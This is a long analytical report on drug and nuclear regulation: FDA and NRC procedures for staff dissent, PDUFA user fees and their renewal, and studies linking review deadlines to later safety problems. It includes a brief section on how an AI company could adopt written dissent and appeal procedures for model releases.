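A reviewer and a director can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to approve a drug, because statistics can't determine whether it is worse to approve drugs that don't work or to delay ones that do. Suppose ten drugs for fatal childhood diseases each have a 20% chance of working. If the FDA approves all ten, about two groups of patients will get a drug that helps, and eight will get infusions that do nothing and carry some risk of infection. If it waits for better trials, the eight groups avoid those infusions, but children in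 the other two may die before the trials finish.

Woodcock told the advisory committee that reviewers work hard to avoid approving useless drugs but think less about the harm of rejecting one that works. Congress had also told the FDA to be flexible about serious diseases. A centre director sees applications from every division, so she can apply one standard to all of them, and she is accountable for the result in a way that a statistician is not. If any reviewer could block an approval, the most cautious person on each team would set the agency's policy.

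These are good reasons for Woodcock to have had the final say on how much uncertainty to accept. They don't explain why she had to announce her conclusion before the reviewers had finished, or why an independent panel couldn't have assessed first how likely the drug was to work. She and Unger disagreed about that likelihood as well as about policy.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does it

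The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants and charges fees to the companies it regulates, has three procedures for dissent. Which one staff use depends mainly on whether the agency has already taken a position. *Chillin’ at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) explains that the non-concurrence process is for staff assigned to review a draft document, while the differing professional opinion programme is for challenges to an established position.

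| Procedure | When staff can use it | Who examines the objection | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC open door | At any time | A manager the employee chooses, up to the commissioners | No formal ruling | None |
| NRC non-concurrence | Before the NRC issues a document | The employee's supervisor and the managers responsible for the document | The official who signs it | None, but the employee can later file a differing professional opinion |
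| NRC differing professional opinion | After the NRC has taken a position | A temporary panel, usually of three, with one member from the employee's list | The head of the office or region | To the NRC's top staff official, or to the commissioners for offices that report to them |
| FDA agency-wide appeal | After the centre director rules | A board led by the chief scientist, on procedure only | The commissioner | None within the agency |

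The NRC's system has advantages over the FDA's agency-wide appeal. Its panel examines the technical question, and an employee who loses can appeal on the substance to someone more senior. Its non-concurrence process also puts the objection and management's answer in writing before the agency acts. A weakness of both systems is that the head of the office whose position is in dispute often makes the first decision.

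Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used both formal procedures. He argued that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should shut down until its owner showed it could withstand that shaking. The NRC rejected his differing professional opinion after a panel reviewed it, and in September 2014 its top staff official turned down his appeal. Like Unger, Peck got a detailed answer and a public record but did not change the decision.

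### Do staff use these procedures, and do they work?

Managers at the FDA's device centre secretly monitored several dissenting scientists. The health department's inspector general found 36 scientific disagreements at the centre between 2008 and 2010, with a sharp drop after it introduced new procedures in 2009, according to RAPS's *CDRH Revises Standard Operating Procedures*. The new procedures may have helped colleagues settle disputes earlier, or staff may have stopped raising them. The inspector general listed how staff felt about expressing differences of opinion among the centre's problems, along with unclear definitions and processes.

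The NRC has reviewed its own system for handling disagreement several times. It set up a special panel in 2001 to study an earlier version, and its inspector general later audited the non-concurrence process. In another evaluation, the NRC collected staff concerns and drafted recommendations for the most common ones.

Delay is still a problem. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended handling differing professional opinions faster, communicating better during the process, and adding "off-ramps" to let staff resolve a dispute without taking it higher. It also recommended basing the effort spent on each objection on the issue's importance for safety. The alliance promotes advanced nuclear power, so it has an interest in quick licensing, but slow answers are bad for dissenters too. President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to decide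 on new reactors within 18 months, which leaves less time for internal disputes.

The FDA's guide on "Gold Standard Science" took effect in August 2025. It includes a section on how to report concerns about whether the agency's work meets its scientific standards (FDA, 2025). This could give staff another way to object, but it doesn't give them an independent ruling on a disputed approval.

### What an AI company could copy

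An AI company could adopt the written part of these procedures without any change in the law. If a researcher thought a new model gave too much help to anyone making a biological weapon, the company could let her attach a signed dissent to the release file and require the responsible executive to answer it in writing before approving the release. It could also forbid that executive from announcing a decision before the safety team has finished its assessment. Given the eteplirsen case, this rule seems at least as important as the right to appeal.

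The company could copy the NRC's panel too, including the member chosen from a list of names the dissenter proposes. The panel would need to examine the technical question and report to someone who had not already taken a side, such as a committee of the board.

The main practical difficulty is time. AI companies release models too often for a 90-day appeal, so a company would need a much shorter limit, perhaps a week for the most serious objections. It would also have to decide whether to delay the release during the appeal. The FDA normally keeps working during a dispute, and it can restrict or withdraw a drug later. A company can do the same with a model that runs only on its own servers. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't get the copies back, so the case for waiting is much stronger.

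Other features of these procedures depend on public law. Unger could argue that eteplirsen did not meet a legal standard, whereas AI companies largely set their own standards. Federal rules also required the FDA to keep the reviewers' objections on file, where Congress could demand them. The NRC tells staff that if they use its dissent procedure, they keep their right to take safety concerns to its inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress. An AI company can invite outside experts to judge a dissent, but it chooses them, controls what they see and can keep their conclusions private.

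## How do user fees work, and what do companies get for them?

Before 1992, a company that applied to sell a new drug in the United States waited more than two years on average for the FDA's decision. In the transcript of the FDA's *Public Meeting on Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, repeated a story from that period about companies that delivered applications by hand and could see others they had dropped off up to a year earlier at the back of the warehouse. The FDA had too few reviewers, and AIDS activists protested that patients with hardly any treatments could not wait.

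For about 40 years, both the FDA and the industry opposed charging companies for reviews. *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, a history by Junod and Janet Woodcock, who later approved eteplirsen, describes the agency's argument that drug review existed to protect the public, so the public should pay for it. Under government rules from 1959, any fees would also have gone to the Treasury, so the FDA had no reason to collect them. In 1983 the agency studied fees in detail and rejected them again. It considered whether to charge every applicant or only the roughly 70% that won approval. Charging only for approvals would have given the FDA a direct financial reason to approve drugs.

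PDUFA avoided that by charging every applicant. It also lets the FDA keep the fees and spend them on reviewers, while Congress continues to fund the agency.

### What companies pay

Companies pay an application fee when they submit a new drug, and an annual programme fee for drugs already approved. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, an application with clinical data costs $4,600,753, and one that needs no clinical data costs half that, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The programme fee is $416,857 per product. Each strength counts as a separate product, up to five per application, so a company selling one pill in three strengths pays about $1.25 million a year. Both fees fell slightly from the year before.

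Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee, and small companies can get it waived for their first application. These exceptions are so common that fee-paying applications made up only 46% of the application workload in 2024, according to slides from the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025). Companies that do pay are charged more as a result, because the FDA sets a yearly revenue target, takes 20% of it from application fees and 80% from programme fees, and divides each part among the expected payers. Without these exceptions, the application fee would be about half as high.

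### Why a fee does not buy approval

The application fee is due on submission, and a company does not get it back if the FDA turns the drug down. The company can then resubmit the same application without paying again. According to preliminary FDA figures, the agency approved in the first round of review 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones filed in fiscal 2024. The other applicants had paid the fee, or used an exemption, without getting a first-round approval.

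The fee formula largely prevents the FDA from earning more by approving more drugs, even though only approved drugs incur programme fees, which supply most of the user-fee revenue. In fiscal 2025 the agency aimed to collect $1,182,992,000 from 2,929 programme fees, or $403,889 each. One more approved product on the list would have lowered each fee by about $138 and left the FDA's target unchanged.

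Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant quoted in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, says companies get timely reviews and more reviewers for their fees, but that the money "does not buy yes." That is accurate for any single application, but it leaves open whether fees and deadlines affect the FDA's decisions overall.

### What companies get

The FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within 12 months and 90% of priority ones within 8. A refusal within that time also meets the goal. The current agreement has 42 such review goals and more than 250 other commitments, including new guidance, public reports and trial programmes. Companies also get advice while designing their trials. The FDA now handles over 4,500 meeting requests a year, and it misses its deadlines for scheduling them far more often than its deadlines for decisions.

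Faster approval is worth much more to a company than the fee. A drug that will sell $600 million a year brings in about $1.6 million a day, so the application fee pays for itself if approval comes three days sooner. That helps to explain why an industry that once fought fees now lobbies to renew them. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce credits PDUFA with cutting review times from an average of more than 29 months to a median of 12 for standard drugs and 8 for priority ones. It also says the program is why about 70% of new medicines now reach American patients first, when 70% used to appear abroad first. Extra reviewers and deadlines should shorten reviews, but where companies launch first also depends on prices and on how fast other countries' regulators work, so PDUFA probably explains only part of that change.

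### Two different budget shares

People often quote the share of the FDA's budget that comes from industry without saying which budget they mean. Fees supply about half of the whole agency's budget, which covers food, tobacco and medical devices as well as drugs. The FDA put that budget at about $7 billion for fiscal 2025, with 51% from public funds. It aimed to raise $1.48 billion from PDUFA fees that year, about a fifth of the total. The rest of the fee income comes from makers of other products, such as generic drugs and devices.

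The FDA has requested $7.2 billion for fiscal 2027. According to National Law Review's *FDA Releases FY 2027 Budget Request*, that includes 1.4% less public money and 7.7% more in fees than Congress enacted for 2026. Those percentages imply that fees would supply about 54% of the total.

Fees pay for a much larger share of prescription drug review. That share rose from 7% in 1993 to 78% in 2024, while total spending on the programme rose from $135 million to $1.78 billion. Public spending on drug review, calculated from these figures, also rose faster than inflation, from about $126 million to $390 million. Fees have therefore added to public money, as Congress intended, but they have grown so much faster that the programme could not run without them.

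The law enforces the principle with a spending trigger. Each year the FDA must spend a minimum amount of public money on drug review before it may spend any fees.

### What a loss of fees would do to review staff

Suppose a drug review programme employs 1,000 people at $300,000 each, including overheads. If fees cover 78% of the cost, they pay for 780 people and public money pays for the other 220.

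A dip in applications would do little harm to the agency's finances. If a fifth of the expected payers did not apply, application fees would fall by 20%, but total fee income would fall by only 4%, or about $9.4 million, the cost of employing 31 people. The agency could cover the gap from its reserve and set higher fees the next year.

It would be far worse if Congress failed to renew the fees by 30 September, because the fee income that pays for all 780 people would stop. Industry and FDA negotiators have discussed lowering the cap on the fee reserve from 14 weeks to 12. A 12-week reserve would last until about Christmas. Federal agencies must normally give staff 60 days' notice of a layoff, so managers would have to send notices in late October, and the reviewers with the best job offers might leave before then.

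In 2022, Congress renewed PDUFA just before the old law expired. The FDA pleaded with companies to pay their programme fees quickly and still had to draw on its reserve, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*.

A cut in public money could also stop the agency from spending its fees. Suppose the trigger in this example is $60 million and Congress provides only $54 million. The agency may not spend $234 million in fees until it finds the missing $6 million elsewhere. It would probably take the money from work that has no fees of its own. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reported that agency sources gave this warning about a House spending bill in 2025. The rule is meant to stop Congress from replacing public money with fees, but it can protect drug review at the expense of other safety work.

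### How other regulators charge

Other medicines regulators get an even larger share of their budgets from industry. *From FDA to MHRA*, a 2022 BMJ investigation by the journalist Maryanne Demasi, reported that the share was 89% at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), 86% at Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and 96% at Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA).

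The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses, apart from some activities that Congress excludes, such as preparing rules for advanced reactors. It charges annual fees and bills by the hour for reviews and inspections. A nuclear company therefore pays more if the staff take longer or ask more questions, whereas a drug company pays the same flat fee however difficult the review is.

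| Regulator | Share of money from industry | Who sets the fees | Where the review deadlines come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, drug review only | 78% | Congress, after the FDA negotiates with industry | Goals negotiated with industry every five years |
| EMA | About 89% | EU legislation | EU legislation |
| MHRA | About 86% | Government regulations | Regulations |
| TGA | About 96% | Government regulations | Regulations |
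| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nearly all, after exclusions | The commission, each year, under a formula from Congress | Law, presidential order and the commission's own schedules |

All these fees have a legal basis, but only the FDA's are set together with performance goals that the agency negotiates with the companies paying them. These negotiations take place every five years, before the FDA's power to charge fees expires. Companies elsewhere can lobby over fees and deadlines, and governments consult them, but they have no equivalent negotiations over how the regulator will work. By this measure, American drug companies may have more influence over their regulator than Australian ones do, even though they supply a smaller share of its money. The Petrie-Flom Center article cites academics who call the FDA "unique in the degree to which industry sets the terms of the agenda."

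A fixed expiry date has an advantage too. It makes Congress re-examine the arrangement regularly, while a permanent fee can go unquestioned for decades.

### The renewal due by September 2027

PDUFA's current version, the seventh, expires on 30 September 2027. Before negotiating the next one, the FDA had to hold a public meeting and take written comments. During the talks it had to meet patient and consumer groups at least once a month and publish minutes of its sessions with industry. Even so, the schedule on the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 sessions with industry and three with the other groups between 4 November 2025 and 9 January 2026. Many of the industry sessions were small working groups on technical matters, but the two sides settled the details in them.

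Procedure and policy overlap in practice, although the FDA says the talks cover only procedure. For example, earlier agreements committed the agency to explore "real-world evidence" (data from ordinary medical care), and critics fear that relying on it will lower the standard of proof.

The negotiations ended in May 2026, and the FDA published the proposed agreement on 14 August. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes it as the first in thirty years to get shorter, cheaper and lighter on hiring. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), Congress would also have to approve three changes to the fees:

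- Companies would pay half the application fee if they included data from at least one phase 1 trial (the earliest tests in people) based in the United States and begun after 1 October 2027.
- Only companies based in the United States could get the small-business waiver.
- A company whose drug was exempt as a rare-disease treatment would pay half the full fee when it first sought approval for a common disease.

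Industry did well in the bargaining over these changes. The FDA initially suggested a $10 million penalty for companies that ran their first human trials abroad, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). Industry got this changed to a discount. In March, it also asked for the new rare-disease charge to be half the normal fee and to apply only once, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA industry make significant progress toward agreement*. The published proposal matches that request.

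The discount is smaller than it looks if the formula for application fees stays as it is. Suppose the FDA needs $300 million from 70 applications, or about $4.3 million each. If half of them qualify for the discount, the full fee has to rise to $5.7 million, and the discounted fee is $2.9 million. Companies that qualify then pay a third less than $4.3 million, and the others pay a third more. If all 70 applications qualify, the discounted fee is $4.3 million and no company saves anything. The American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, doubts in *PDUFA VIII* that the discount will bring many trials to the US, because it does not address the delays that lead companies to start abroad.

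For reviewers, the most important proposal may be an outside assessment of how the FDA handles applications in the first round. One of its aims is to reduce "avoidable" complete response letters, in which the agency declines to approve a drug in its current form. The Chamber of Commerce argues that the FDA sends too many of these for drugs it later approves. Many of the letters concern faults at a factory, and new meetings before and after inspections could help companies fix those sooner without weakening any standard. But a drug may win approval on the second attempt because the first refusal made the company produce better evidence. If the assessment counted such refusals as avoidable, it would put pressure on the decision itself, which the deadlines do not directly do.

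The FDA held a public meeting on the proposal in September and took comments until 16 October. It must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. The trade group BIO (2026), which negotiated for the biotechnology industry, supports the agreement. Consumer groups have asked for more attention to public health outcomes and better data access for independent researchers. Congress may add many other provisions, because members regard the renewal as a must-pass bill. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) lists the rules on accelerated approval among the possible additions.

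### Do fees protect the FDA from politics?

Fees give the FDA some protection from politicians' budget cuts. The White House's request for fiscal 2026 proposed cutting the agency's public money by 11.4%, but fees were due to rise by 4%, so the total would fall by only 3.9%, according to the FDA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Summary*.

The cushion from fees does not make the FDA independent of Congress or the administration. Congress has to authorise the agency to collect and spend fees, and annual programme fees are not due until it passes a spending law for the year. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's article, the FDA stops collecting fees during government shutdowns. Fees did not prevent the 2025 layoffs, and the proposed discount for American trials shows that an administration can use fees for its industrial policy.

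In February 2026, companies learned that their fees had paid part of the severance for the dismissed staff. According to minutes published by the FDA (2026), they objected that the fees were for reviewing drugs, and said the agency had assured them it would either set unused funds aside to rehire staff or return the money through lower fees. The FDA replied that severance was a legitimate cost, and that companies would gain overall because the layoffs made lower fees possible. The industry's negotiators answered that they had not asked for the layoffs.

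## Do fees and deadlines change reviewers' decisions?

PDUFA gave the FDA fees, deadlines and extra staff together, so it is hard to separate their effects on drug safety. Fees might make reviewers more lenient towards the companies that fund their jobs, deadlines might rush them into missing problems, and extra staff might let the agency work faster without taking less care. The drugs may also have changed. If companies began to submit more novel medicines, or to launch more of them in the United States before other countries had used them, more safety problems would emerge later even if reviewers were as strict as before.

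### Comparing drugs from before and after 1992

In *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings*, Frank and colleagues (2014) counted the drugs that later left the market for safety reasons or received a new boxed warning, the most prominent warning on an American drug label. With up to 16 years of follow-up, this happened to 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the act and 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. Average approval time fell from 34 months to 16, according to PNHP, an association of doctors that campaigns for public health insurance.

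Frank and colleagues wrote that they could not establish causality. Their comparison measures only the combined effect of everything that changed. For example, if hurried reviews caused safety problems in an extra 6 drugs per 100, riskier drugs added another 3, and the new staff prevented 3.5, the total increase would be 5.5, which is the gap they found. The increase would also be 5.5 if hurried reviews did no harm and riskier drugs accounted for all of it.

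An earlier study, *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Hass, Lutter and colleagues, 2006), found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings before and after the act. Several of the researchers worked at the FDA. The team counted warnings because withdrawals are rare and can depend on things other than a drug's safety. But half of boxed warnings appeared after a drug had been on sale for 12 years, as PNHP notes, so a study published in 2006 would have missed many of the warnings that newer drugs eventually received.

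Canada began charging companies for drug reviews in the mid-1990s. *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) found that regulators and companies eventually withdrew 4.2% of the drugs approved there from 1990 to 2009, and that this share did not change over the four five-year periods. Reports of side effects rose about ninefold between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled, so Canada may have become much better at noticing harm. Lexchin thought a steady withdrawal rate might therefore mean weaker reviews.

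Lexchin's reading seems to conflict with the arithmetic. If ten dangerous drugs get through review and the system catches half, it withdraws five. If it later catches every dangerous drug that gets through and still withdraws five, only five got through, so reviews have improved. His reading needs a further assumption, such as that officials had become more reluctant to withdraw drugs they knew to be harmful. He wrote that only the Canadian regulator's internal documents could settle the matter.

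### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a sharper test in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, using only drugs submitted since PDUFA began. All of these drugs came under the same fee system, so the arrival of fees could not explain a difference between the two groups.

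Drugs approved just before a deadline reportedly had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a new boxed warning. Both estimates were very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA economists challenged the findings in the same journal, and the agency published its own list of 314 drugs. The FDA used nearly the same definition of a deadline approval and followed the drugs to the end of 2007.

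| FDA's own count | Approved just before the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 88 | 226 |
| Later withdrawn for safety | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) |
| Later given a new boxed warning | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) |

These counts give odds ratios of about 2.2 for withdrawals and 1.4 for boxed warnings, far below the original estimates. Neither ratio was statistically significant. If deadline approvals were no riskier than others, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 19% of the time for withdrawals and 40% for warnings. The deadline group still did worse on both measures, so the FDA's figures do not show that deadlines are harmless.

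With only 11 withdrawals, a single drug can substantially affect the comparison. Vioxx, the painkiller that David Graham warned about, is in the deadline group because the FDA approved it after 5.9 months, just inside a six-month goal. If it had been in the other group, the withdrawal rates would have been 4.6% and 3.1%, and the gap would have been half as large.

The drugs approved "at other times" are also a mixed group. They include Orlaam, a treatment for opioid addiction that the FDA approved in 18 days, and Zelnorm, a bowel drug that took 29 months and three rounds of review. Both later left the market. The FDA may approve a drug with excellent data early, and may refuse one with worrying data at first, then approve it after the company submits better evidence. Neither kind of drug is a close match for one approved on its due date. The ideal comparison would be with an equally difficult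 application whose reviewers had more time.

### The larger study of 2012

Carpenter returned to the question with a different team and more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). They first tested whether deadlines changed the timing of decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008.

The deadlines clearly affected when the FDA approved drugs. Priority drugs, which the FDA considers a major advance or the only good treatment, had a six-month deadline. Among those still under review, the approval rate in the sixth month was eight times the rate in the fourth. It fell almost twelvefold by the eighth month, when a decision no longer counted towards the goal. Before PDUFA, the sixth month had been a slow one for approvals.

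The evidence from standard drugs is even better. The FDA's deadline for reviewing them was 12 months until 1997 and 10 months afterwards, and the peak in approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth. Companies paid fees under both deadlines, so the start of fees cannot explain the move. The approval rate was also higher when the FDA's drug centre had more staff, which suggests that hiring sped up reviews too.

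The results on safety are less certain. Carpenter and colleagues examined 337 drugs, controlling for the disease treated, year of submission, priority review, the number of existing drugs for the same disease, and the company's number of previous approvals. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had more safety alerts. Companies discontinued some dosage forms of these drugs slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

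Carpenter and colleagues also matched deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, but matching adjusts only for recorded characteristics. If reviewers spent the full ten months on a drug because something in the data bothered them, and no recorded variable reflected that concern, the drug's later problems would look like an effect of the deadline.

Three FDA researchers, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables, which are factors that could affect both when a drug is approved and how safe it proves to be. They also found what they called several clear errors in the data. The FDA has an interest in the answer, but that does not make the objection wrong.

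Carpenter and colleagues suspected that deadlines could make approved drugs less safe by rushing the last stage of the review, when reviewers and the company settle the label. The label sets out doses, warnings and which patients should not take the drug, so a hurried label can make a reasonable approval dangerous. FDA staff had told the health department's inspector general in 2003 that deadlines led them to rush this step.

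Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an outside advisory committee than earlier drugs. Drugs approved near the deadline seemed to get fewer committee reviews than others in the same period, but that result was significant in only one of their two models.

The FDA's current goals give it two months more than it had for most of the drugs in these studies. The extra time could have weakened any effect of rushing, or moved it to the later deadline.

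### What an odds ratio means for 100 drugs

The odds of an event are the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number in which it doesn't. If a problem is rare, an odds ratio of 3.27 means that a drug is roughly 3.27 times as likely to have it. Readers often interpret odds ratios this way, but the interpretation becomes less accurate as the problem becomes more common.

In the FDA's list, 19 of the 226 drugs approved at other times later received a new boxed warning and 207 did not, so the odds were 19 to 207, or 0.092. Multiplying these odds by 3.27 gives odds of 0.30 for the deadline drugs. Dividing 0.30 by one plus itself (0.30 ÷ 1.30) converts the odds to a probability of about 0.23.

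If about 8 of every 100 drugs approved at other times get a new boxed warning, about 23 of every 100 approved just before a deadline would get one. The risk is 2.75 times as high, an increase of about 15 drugs per 100. Most drugs approved just before a deadline, about 77 of every 100, would never get one.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because the odds ratio is adjusted for disease and other factors, while the starting risk is an unadjusted average. Carpenter and colleagues' standard error also implies a wide range for the odds ratio, from about 1.2 to 8.7, or 10 to 44 warnings per 100 deadline drugs. The FDA's own count of 11 per 100 is near the bottom of that range.

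### Later tests of the same idea

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) supports the deadline effect with a different sample of 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Almost a third later had a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning or another serious safety notice. The rate of these events was 1.9 times as high for products approved close to their deadline as for other products (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05).

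Products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events of products with longer reviews, which we wouldn't expect if speed itself were dangerous. The most likely explanation is that reviewers finish early when an application is straightforward. If so, safety problems would be concentrated among difficult applications, either all of them or only those that reviewers have to finish by a fixed date.

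By contrast, the economist Mary Olson found in her data for *The Risk We Bear* (2008) that drugs with faster reviews later had more reports of serious side effects. But reports of side effects are a different measure from official safety actions. A widely used drug has more reports even if it is no more dangerous, and researchers have to estimate how many people took it.

FDA researchers found no deadline effect when they used the agency's internal records. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, studied 219 drugs that companies submitted after November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had been withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 had received a new boxed warning. Neither the number of patients in the trials nor the timing of approval relative to the deadline predicted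 these outcomes.

Drugs that had a boxed warning at approval or received priority review were more likely to have problems later. The researchers concluded that reviewers probably could not have foreseen these problems from the data they had. That is plausible for rare side effects, which may appear only after hundreds of thousands of people take a drug. But with only 11 withdrawals, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of deadlines.

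Priority review is hard to interpret because it gives reviewers less time but also goes to drugs that are new in some important way or treat serious diseases. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of rare-disease drugs approved between 1999 and 2018, linked priority review to safety events in a simple comparison. But priority review was not among the factors that still predicted those events when several were analyzed together.

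More recent research has not settled the dispute over deadlines. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, published in January 2026, counted safety actions after approval for 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took at least one action for 36 of them, mostly by adding to the ordinary warnings on the label. Only six received a new boxed warning, and two left the market. Accelerated approval is separate from the review deadline, so these figures do not show whether hurrying to meet a deadline made the drugs less safe.

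These studies make it very likely that deadlines cause approvals to bunch, but it is uncertain how much harm the bunching does. The largest estimates come from small numbers of events, and every study relies on the assumption that drugs approved near a deadline would otherwise have been like the rest. Giving randomly chosen applications an extra two months would avoid that assumption, but nobody has run such an experiment.

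### The December rush

Reviewers are also affected by dates other than the deadlines set in law or in agreements with industry. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that December accounted for 18.6% of drug approvals across the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, more than twice the average for other months. In the United States alone, December's share was about 15%.

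Approvals also rose in the last ten days or so of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. Neither holiday had the same effect where people do not celebrate it. The regulators had different review deadlines, and the FDA's accounting year ends in September, so official targets cannot easily explain the pattern. Cohen and colleagues think that reviewers try to finish pending reviews before a natural break.

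Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of side effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. Drugs approved at the end of a month showed a similar difference. The December effect was stronger in years when an unusually large share of approvals came in that month, as one would expect if heavier workloads led to hastier reviews.

Cohen and colleagues tested two innocent explanations for the excess side effects among drugs approved in December. These drugs were no more novel than others in their chemistry or in how they worked, so regulators did not seem to be saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. Companies did not seem to be timing risky applications to come due in December either, because the excess appeared only in drugs that the FDA actually approved that month, not in those whose official deadline fell then.

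These checks strengthen the case that reviews were rushed, though novelty is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Side-effect reports are also only suspicions sent in by doctors, patients and companies. The difference remained in American data after the researchers adjusted for how widely patients used each drug.

Cohen and colleagues roughly estimated the deaths involved. About 77 drugs won approval each December in the United States and the European Union, and an ordinary drug had about 1,200 reports, so an extra 20% comes to roughly 18,500 reports. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives 1,400 deaths a year. Under other assumptions, the estimate rose to 9,000.

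The calculation assumes that a more careful review would have prevented every additional reported death. Some of those patients would have died anyway, and many deaths that drugs cause never reach the database. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low, and it is best read as showing that a 20% increase would matter a great deal if it is real.

Cohen and colleagues suggested limiting the number of approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous 11 months. Alternatively, regulators could look again in January at drugs they had approved during the rush. Either measure would delay some useful drugs, but only by a few weeks in most cases.

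### What patients gain from faster approval

A faster review can save lives even if it lets through a larger number of dangerous drugs, but no database records the patients who died waiting for a medicine.

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that faster access to drugs under PDUFA was worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It compares this with a loss of at most about 56,000 years from drugs that companies submitted in PDUFA's first two five-year periods and that later left the market for safety reasons.

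Philipson and colleagues called their estimate of the harm an "extreme upper bound" because two of their assumptions exaggerate it. They blamed PDUFA for every drug withdrawal they counted, although some dangerous drugs would have passed a slower review as well. They also assumed that no patient had benefited from any of the withdrawn drugs.

The estimate of the years of life gained is indirect. It is based on how much patients and companies gained, in dollars, from having drugs on sale sooner, not on a count of patients who lived longer. Philipson and Sun put that gain at $18 billion to $31 billion, which converts to 180,000 to 310,000 years at $100,000 per year of life.

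Some of those "years of life" are therefore company profits. In the published version of the study, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that companies gained $7 billion to $11 billion and patients gained $7 billion to $20 billion. At the same rate, the patients' share is worth 70,000 to 200,000 years of life. Profits can pay for future research, but they don't lengthen patients' lives now.

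The estimate of harm has a more serious weakness, because it relies on side-effect reports that people send to the FDA voluntarily. Philipson and colleagues used these reports to attribute 1,349 deaths to Vioxx, while Graham's higher estimate implies 26,000 to 56,000. The reports miss most of the deaths, so an estimate based on them can't be treated as an upper bound on the harm.

The net result then depends on what a slower FDA would have done about Vioxx. It might have noticed the heart risk and refused the drug, or approved it later. The table covers both possibilities, using Graham's two estimates of the number of people harmed. It assumes that 30% to 40% of them died and that each person who died lost 16 years of life, about the figure Philipson and colleagues used. In the last column, approval comes 18 months later, matching the fall in average approval times, and Vioxx leaves the market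 on its actual withdrawal date. The table also assumes that sales were spread evenly over the years.

| Estimate of extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths | Years of life lost if a slower review would have stopped Vioxx | Years of life lost if it would only have delayed Vioxx |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, 28,000 | 134,000 to 179,000 | 38,000 to 50,000 |
| Higher, 88,000 to 139,000 | 422,000 to 890,000 | 118,000 to 249,000 |

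If the lower estimate is right and a slower review would only have delayed Vioxx, the harm is smaller than even the lowest estimate of what patients gained from faster access. If the higher estimate is right and a slower review would have stopped the drug, the harm from this one drug exceeds all the gains, including the companies' profits.

More time with the application might not have exposed the danger of Vioxx, since FDA officials disagreed about the early signs and the trial that ended its sales showed a difference only after 18 months. A longer review would probably just have delayed approval. But the calculation depends on what a less hurried review would have found, which nobody knows.

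The totals also combine drugs that differ widely. Early approval is most valuable for a fatal disease with no other treatment, such as AIDS in the early 1990s. Vioxx was a painkiller with many alternatives. According to PNHP, very few of the 32 withdrawn drugs in Frank and colleagues' study had clearly unique benefits when the FDA approved them. So the FDA might keep most of the gains from speed even if it took longer to review drugs whose patients already have a reasonable alternative. It would have to grant priority review more selectively, since Vioxx received it and had a six-month deadline.

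Cohen and colleagues add that rushing might help if regulators are normally too cautious. In that case, though, relaxing the standard for all drugs would make more sense than relaxing it only for those that happen to reach a reviewer in December.

### Do reviewers favour the companies that pay?

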